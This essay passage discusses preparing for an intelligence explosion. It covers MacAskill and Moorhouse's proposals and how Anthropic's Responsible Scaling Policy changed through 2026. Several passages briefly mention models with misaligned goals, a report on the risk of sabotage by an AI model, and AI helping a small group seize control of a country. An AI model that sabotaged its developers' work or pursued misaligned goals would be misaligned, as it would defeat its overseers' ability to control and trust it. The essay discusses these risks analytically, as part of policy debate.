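MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find faster. But other problems may arise before a trustworthy superintelligence exists. A small group could use less advanced AI to seize control of a country, and any superintelligence built there afterwards would probably work for that group.

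Some preparations also take time that AI can't shorten much. Countries need years to negotiate treaties, and political terms last for years, so the people in office when an explosion begins will probably still be there when it matters most. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how this could affect decisions by imagining the past century's events happening ten times as fast while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would then last thirty-one hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

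Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. A country might well prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The argument is weaker for a country confident of winning, and it assumes that the winner will keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such promises are very hard to make credible, though they hope AI could help to enforce them.

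They also worry that each advance will look modest and that people will never agree that something serious has begun. They propose agreeing on a trigger point in advance, such as when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' labour. People would first have to agree on how to count labour, since AI can write most of a company's code while people still do most of the remaining work. Any dispute about whether an explosion had started would then narrow to a dispute about a measurement.

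MacAskill and Moorhouse consider several ways to slow an intelligence explosion. A country with a long lead could use part of it to proceed more cautiously, and mandatory testing before release could reduce the peak rate of change. They also suggest starting the explosion earlier. If companies made more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would be left for the feedback loop to produce later, and progress might be less abrupt. This is the least convincing of their suggestions, because it uses up the preparation time that the rest of their case depends on.

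### When companies set their own triggers

Setting a threshold with a fixed response lets people agree on what to do before they know whom the decision will hurt. Anthropic adopted this approach in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability. According to PC Gamer, the original text said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

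The company later loosened several of these commitments. In May 2025, the same month it activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level's security had to stop. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently. A model would reach that threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had mitigated the risks from models with misaligned goals.

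Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that the new version dropped both the implied promise to pause and the entry-level researcher threshold. The remaining threshold for AI research is reached only if the pace of progress doubles. The timing invites suspicion, but Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

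Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also been slow to act, and some safeguards for later levels might be impossible without their help.

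The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one company pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious objection to a long pause by a single company. But every company can use the same argument, including the one the others are worried about, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

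Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. It also gave the company a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. They think it is better for the company to be honest about a promise it would probably not keep. They still regret losing the pause as a signal, because a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release will cause much less alarm than a pause would. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without matching Anthropic's additional transparency.

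The new policy still has triggers, but they lead to milder responses. METR's central estimate for October 2026 put Anthropic at about its threshold for dramatic acceleration. At that threshold, the February policy promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. It doesn't require a pause, though Anthropic clarified in April that it can still choose to pause.

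Conditional promises could partly solve the problem of acting alone. Anthropic has committed to following its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If rivals made similar promises, each would need proof of what the others were doing, and auditors inside every company could help provide it. This idea has some support among the companies' own staff. Fortune (2026) reported that senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the July open letter on controlling the pace of AI development.

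Governments could also take the decision away from the companies. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, including tests for automated research, and for an agency that could block or withdraw a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He compared this to the way aviation regulators inspect aircraft.

Such an agency would face the same ambiguous test results as Anthropic, so the law would have to specify who bears the burden of proof. With results like those in biology, a company could go ahead if officials had to prove its model dangerous, but not if the company had to prove it safe, as American drug makers must for a new medicine. Requiring proof of safety would also delay harmless models whose developers couldn't provide it, and this could happen often while the tests remain as poor as Anthropic found them.
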